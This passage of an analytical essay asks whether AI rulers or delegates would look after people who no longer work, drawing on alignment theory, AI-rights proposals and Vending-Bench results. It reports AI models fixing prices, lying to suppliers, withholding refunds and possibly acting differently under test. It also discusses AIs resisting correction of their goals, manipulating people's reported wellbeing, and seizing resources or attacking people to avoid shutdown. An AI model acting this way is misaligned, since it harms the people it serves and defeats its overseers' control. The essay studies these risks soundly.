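Kulveit and colleagues base their argument mainly on the history of states that needed taxpayers and soldiers, and on a comparison with rentier states. The history shows that this dependence helped people win their rights, but it doesn't show that people would lose those rights without it. People could also use their votes, while governments still needed them, to secure ownership of AI companies or a legal claim on the companies' profits. Kulveit and colleagues worry that companies would use their growing wealth to prevent this, and they admit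 that nobody yet has a convincing plan for avoiding the outcome they warn of.

### An AI that rules

An AI that ruled in its own right would lack even the limited ties that a human ruler has to people. It might also not need anyone's consent, because other AI systems could staff its army and government. If, as Thompson assumes, it gave human welfare no weight, v would be close to zero. Its only reason to look after people would then be its share of what they produced, and it would lose that reason when they produced less than they used.

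People would also lose the threat to make no spare zinc until the AI pays in advance, which saves them in Thompson's bleakest case. An AI with its own mines wouldn't need their zinc.

Thompson remarks that a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal. This is true of the things people make, but not necessarily of the land they live on, the rivers that could cool its computers or the sunlight that falls on their fields, which are valuable to an AI whether or not anyone works. Such an AI could therefore have less reason than a stationary bandit to take what people produce, but more reason to force them off their land.

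An AI that no longer needed people's work might still leave them alone if it wanted little, or if getting resources from space took less effort than fighting over farmland. It might also want something only people can supply, such as original human art or an audience. It would then still have a stake in their output, and a reason to look after as many people as it needed to supply it.

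## Whether an AI delegate's stake could be tied to human welfare

Unlike farmers ruled by a bandit, people who appoint an AI delegate can choose its terms. They could give it a share of wages instead of output, or reward it for people's health, so that it would still gain by looking after people when machines did most of the work. Whether this would help depends first on what a share or reward means to an AI.

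### What counts as a stake for an AI

A king wants tax revenue because he can spend it on palaces, soldiers and his children, but an AI may have no use for money. Suppose a government pays 1% of national income each year into an account in the name of an AI delegate trained only to process benefit claims quickly. The money gives the delegate no reason to act differently.

Income can motivate an AI in two ways. Its developers may train it to increase income, for instance by scoring it on its bank balance. The stake is then whatever the training rewards, and the AI needn't own anything. Or the AI may have some other goal that money helps it reach. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers and would value income because it buys computing power.

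Training doesn't always give an AI the goal its developers intended, and may not give it one stable goal. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, suggests that an advanced AI may act on different preferences in different settings, so that no single ranking of outcomes explains all its choices. Such a delegate might pursue higher wages when it drafts a budget and something else when it negotiates with another country's AI. If this hypothesis is right, a stake that worked in every test could still fail once the delegate was governing.

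### Four possible claims

Suppose training works and the delegate pursues exactly the quantity people choose. The clinic for people past working age, which adds nothing to output, is a good test of each choice.

| What the delegate gains from | Its reason to build the clinic | A harmful way to gain more |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | None | Move people off land that machines could use |
| Wages | The nurses' pay | Cut pensions so that old people go back to work |
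| Median income | None, unless free care counts as income | Take from the poorest and give to those in the middle |
| An index of health and reported wellbeing | The patients' better health | Persuade people to give happier answers |

A share of wages has an advantage over a share of output because the delegate loses when machines take people's jobs. That gives it a reason to keep people's work valuable, perhaps by training them or by holding back the machines. But the clinic's patients earn no wages, and the delegate would gain just as much if the nurses earned the same pay for any other work. It would also gain if people retired later. If it received a tenth of wages and a million seventy-year-olds went back to jobs paying 10 a year each, it would receive an extra million a year.

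The median income is the income of the person in the middle when everyone stands in order from poorest to richest. Suppose five people have incomes of 2, 4, 10, 20 and 30, and the two poorest are pensioners. The median is 10. If the delegate can move money around without reducing the total of 66, it gets the highest median by giving three people 22 each and the pensioners nothing. The median also rises if the pensioners die, because the middle person of the three who remain has 20.

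Only the index counts the patients' recovery for its own sake. Even so, the delegate would compare the clinic with everything else that raises the index. If one unit of spending adds 2 points when spent on the clinic, 5 on vaccines, and 8 on messages that persuade people to report being happier, the delegate pays for the messages first. Perrier calls such influence a manipulation externality. When a factory pollutes a town, the residents can still judge that they are worse off, but manipulation changes the judgement itself. The index may also miss some of the people it is meant to protect. Someone with advanced dementia often can't answer a questionnaire, so the clinic could improve his life without improving the reported average.

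Governments might choose a worse measure even if they had a better one. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine use a model by MacInnes and colleagues in which states can keep only arrangements that survive competition with other states. If a new technology allows both better lives and a harsher society that competes more successfully, states may have to adopt the harsher one. A country whose delegate pursued health and wellbeing could lose to a neighbour whose delegate pursued output and spent it on weapons.

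### Why a partial measure fails

Each of the four claims measures only part of what people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that a capable AI with a partial measure can leave people worse off than if it had done nothing. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but can change them only through a robot. He gives the robot a measure that leaves out at least one of those attributes. The robot keeps rearranging the world to raise its score, within the limits of available resources.

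They illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. The overall value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, because users' attention is limited. The designer rewards the system only for revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

As an invented example, suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1 and diversity and wellbeing each start at 7, for a total value of 16.

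| | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and wellbeing, each | The system's score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| At the end | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system does what its designer hoped. It then keeps raising its score by shifting attention away from diversity and wellbeing, until the total value is lower than at the start. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, total value eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes they rewarded. A government that reviewed its delegate during the early years could conclude that the measure was working.

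Their theorem applies when a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad for people, for example when each further unit of a good adds less and less to people's lives compared with the resources it uses. Under this condition, a robot that pursues an incomplete measure to the limit will bring people's welfare down to any given level, however low, or below it, as long as something left out of the measure can fall far enough.

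The proof starts with all the possible states of the world in which people have at least the named level of welfare. The condition guarantees that the robot's score has a maximum among these states. The robot can still beat that maximum by taking a little more from something the measure leaves out and spending it on something the measure includes. So the highest scores overall are in states where people are below the named level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that if the condition fails, there is some incomplete measure that a robot could pursue without this result.

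The theorem assumes that every attribute uses up resources and none creates any, so a healthier population never makes more output possible. This excludes the cases Olson relied on. If healthy workers do produce more, a delegate with a stake in output will stop cutting their health care once further cuts would lose it more than they save. The theorem is a better guide to what happens to things that never return the resources they use, like the clinic. It also assumes that the robot is persistent and capable enough to reach the best possible score. A weaker delegate might never get past the stage at which everyone gains.

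*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, gives reasons to expect that people who tried to put everything they care about into the measure would leave something out. It compares an AI's reward to a legal contract. Contracts have gaps because nobody can write a term for every possible event and because some terms would be too costly to enforce. Designers of AI systems face similar limits, so the paper advises them to plan for a gap between an AI's goals and people's.

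Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to forbid the robot from changing anything its measure leaves out, so that every gain in its score is a real gain. A delegate under this rule could raise median income only if care for old people stayed as it was. The rule would protect an existing clinic but never lead the delegate to build a new one. The delegate would also have to know everything it must leave alone, and that list is long and partly unknown.

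The other remedy is for people to change the measure regularly. This fails if the robot may waste resources, because it could ruin something valuable for a tiny gain before anyone responded. The safest choice would then be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot reduces one attribute only when doing so increases another. People can then reward it for increasing whichever attribute they currently want more of, relative to the resources it takes. Each period leaves them better off as long as the robot changes the world slowly enough for them to react.

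Combining both remedies gives the best result. In each period, people reward the robot only for the attribute they most want more of and the one they could most easily spare, and the robot doesn't change the other attributes. Resources move from where they do least good to where they do most, until moving them no longer helps.

Under this arrangement the clinic might well get built. If old people's care became what voters wanted most, they would add it to the measure for the next period. People would then be protected by their power to change the delegate's instructions, which is a form of consent. But the delegate would have a reason to resist the change, because a new measure would lower its score on the present one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recognise that their remedy requires the robot not to interfere.

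Later writers have connected the problem to human delegation. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, cites the theorem in discussing what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which someone acts on another's behalf but has different goals. The person who delegates loses when the agent pursues his own goals, and also has to pay to monitor him. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) makes the same comparison, and notes that it underlies several current approaches to alignment, including some that use the fact that one side knows things the other doesn't.

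Perrier raises the difficulty that some people may have rights that no amount of goods can replace. A longer list of goods would not remove it. Suppose a woman regards her vote as such a right, and an index gives the vote 5 points and every 1,000 of income 1 point. A delegate that follows the index would take away her vote if that raised her income by more than 5,000, and would record that she was better off. Giving the vote more points would only increase the income gain needed to outweigh it. People may disagree about which rights are irreplaceable, but an index that adds everything together treats them all as replaceable.

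### AI agents told to make money

Researchers have already given AI systems a simple stake by scoring them on money. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson of the AI safety company Andon Labs, tests how well an AI model can run a simulated vending machine business. Early models were often too incompetent to be ruthless. In one run, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to stock its machine, looked for a support team that didn't exist and announced that the business had closed. It later emailed to complain that it was still being charged fees.

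Anthropic also had AI agents run real shops, in an experiment called Project Vend and in a December 2025 test with the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Briefly's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel*, the agent in the *Journal* test received $1,000 to run a kiosk. It ordered a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business.

The models soon became much better at making money. In the current version of the simulation, a model starts with $500, has a year to negotiate with suppliers, set prices and deal with customers, and is scored only on its final bank balance. Futurism reported that in early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 across five runs. In a version where several models run competing machines at one location, Claude, which had been instructed to maximise profit, formed a cartel to fix prices. It also avoided paying refunds, according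 to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*.

Later models showed no steady trend. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refunded every customer with a faulty item and still earned more in the competition than Claude Opus 4.7, which refunded none, but GPT-5.5 also joined price cartels. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels than its predecessors and showed no sign of their deceptive or power-seeking behaviour, but made less money. Claude Fable 5 was deceptive again in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, where it falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock, and it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

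In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. In the same week, Andon Labs ran it against GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in a simulated vending competition. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers.

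Both trade publications report that Opus 5 won the competition with about $11,182. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that figure as Opus 5's average when it ran a machine alone. In the competition, TechFeed puts Opus 5 second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400. TechFeed is probably right, since it gives separate figures for the two tests.

The refunds are the part of this evidence most relevant to a delegate. Like the clinic, a refund costs money and earns nothing unless the customer can affect the score, perhaps by buying elsewhere. The cartels are less relevant because the operator of one machine has no encompassing interest. A ruler with a share of a whole country's output would lose when cartels reduced trade, and so would have a reason to break them up.

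Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 behaved better than the models that cheated, even though they had the same kind of goal. The difference must therefore have come from something other than the stake, presumably their training.

A simulated shop is very different from a government. Nobody suffers when a simulated customer loses a dollar, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Skill in one simulation also may not carry over to another. In *AutoVend* (2026), which tests agents on a network of vending machines where every restocking visit costs money, four of the five agents did worse than a simple stock-control rule.

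### Giving AI systems property

Salib and Goldstein suggest giving AI systems a stake in peace. Under present law, a company owns its AI system and may switch it off or retrain it if their goals differ. An AI that expects this may try to overpower people first, and people who foresee that may try to disable it before it can.

In their example, each side gets 3,000 if both leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual peace to mutual attack.

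An agreement between humans and AIs not to fight would be useless, because the winner could ignore the courts. Salib and Goldstein therefore want the law to let AI systems make small contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. If both sides gain 3 from each trade, then after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking.

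This calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say discounting would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but that is true only if trade is frequent enough. For an AI with a yearly discount factor of 0.95, trading forever is worth 20 times the yearly gain. That exceeds 5,000 only if the AI gains more than 250 a year, which takes at least 84 trades. With 50 trades a year, peace would never be worth more than 3,000. An AI that dealt with a whole economy could easily make far more trades, but their value would still have to be large compared with what it could seize.

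Even when trade is worth more than war, either side may attack because it fears the other will. Salib and Goldstein think people could reduce this fear by granting the rights early, while AI systems are still weak. People would then give up profits they could have taken by force, which would signal that they meant to cooperate.

The proposal depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think people might still have something to sell even if AI systems became better at every task, depending on what the AI lacked. If it were short of advanced computer chips, it might pay people to maintain its machines, because people don't need such chips to live. But if it were short of electricity, it would do better to take the power that people use and let them starve.

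A man who can no longer work has no labour to sell in either case. He could buy care from an AI if he had savings, or his family or government could buy it for him. Property rights may give the AI a reason not to destroy its customers, but they give it no reason to build a clinic for people who can't pay.

The most obvious objection is that property would make AI systems more powerful. An AI could save its earnings until it was strong enough to win a war easily, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have no reason to keep trading. They propose attaching duties to the rights. The law would forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons or political influence, and would require them to disclose how they used their computing power. AI systems would also have no right to copy themselves and no general right to privacy. These rules would work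 only while people could still detect and punish violations.

Another objection is that people might be unable to take back an AI's property rights. Salib and Goldstein reply that people would probably unite to do so if an AI did something frightening enough. But this reply weakens their main argument, because the easier it is for people to cancel an AI's rights, the less reason the AI has to trust them.

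### Whether an AI could share people's harms

Salib and Goldstein also suggest a threat that would take effect even if people lost a war. They call it a dead-hand system, after a Soviet system that could launch nuclear weapons if the country's leaders were dead. In an emergency, it would cripple the world's production of the most advanced AI chips. This would greatly harm an AI but harm people much less, since most ordinary computing uses other hardware.

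This may be the closest their proposal comes to shared vulnerability, but it is a punishment for attacking people. It gives the AI no reason to clean a river or build a clinic, because neglecting people would not trigger the punishment.

Engineers could make an AI directly share some of the harms people face. If its data centre used the same power grid as a hospital and the law barred the data centre from having its own generators, a blackout would affect both. The AI would then have a reason to keep the grid working, as long as its goal required it to keep running. A drought would also harm the AI if the data centre needed river water for cooling. But water that carries cholera can still cool computers, so the AI would lose nothing directly when people fell ill from drinking it.

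Designers might then create an artificial link, for example by cutting the AI's computing power whenever old people's health got worse. This differs from shared vulnerability because someone has to measure their health and connect the result to the AI's computing power. The AI could protect itself just as well by corrupting the measurement as by improving the care, whereas a king who drinks from the river gains nothing by changing the report on its water. The artificial link gives the AI another stake in a measure, and anything the measure misses goes unprotected.

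An AI might also care about people without sharing their harms. A mother whose children live abroad wants them to have clean water even though she never drinks it. In the rule for when a ruler pays for a measure, such concern would count towards v, his gain apart from his share of output. Developers would have to instill this concern through training and, like the author of a welfare index, could not list everything that makes a life go well.

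The vending machine tests suggest that training can make a model treat others better even when its instructions are to make money, but that the improvement may not last. Opus 4.8 dealt honestly in May 2026, and by July its successor was breaking agreements and lying to suppliers.
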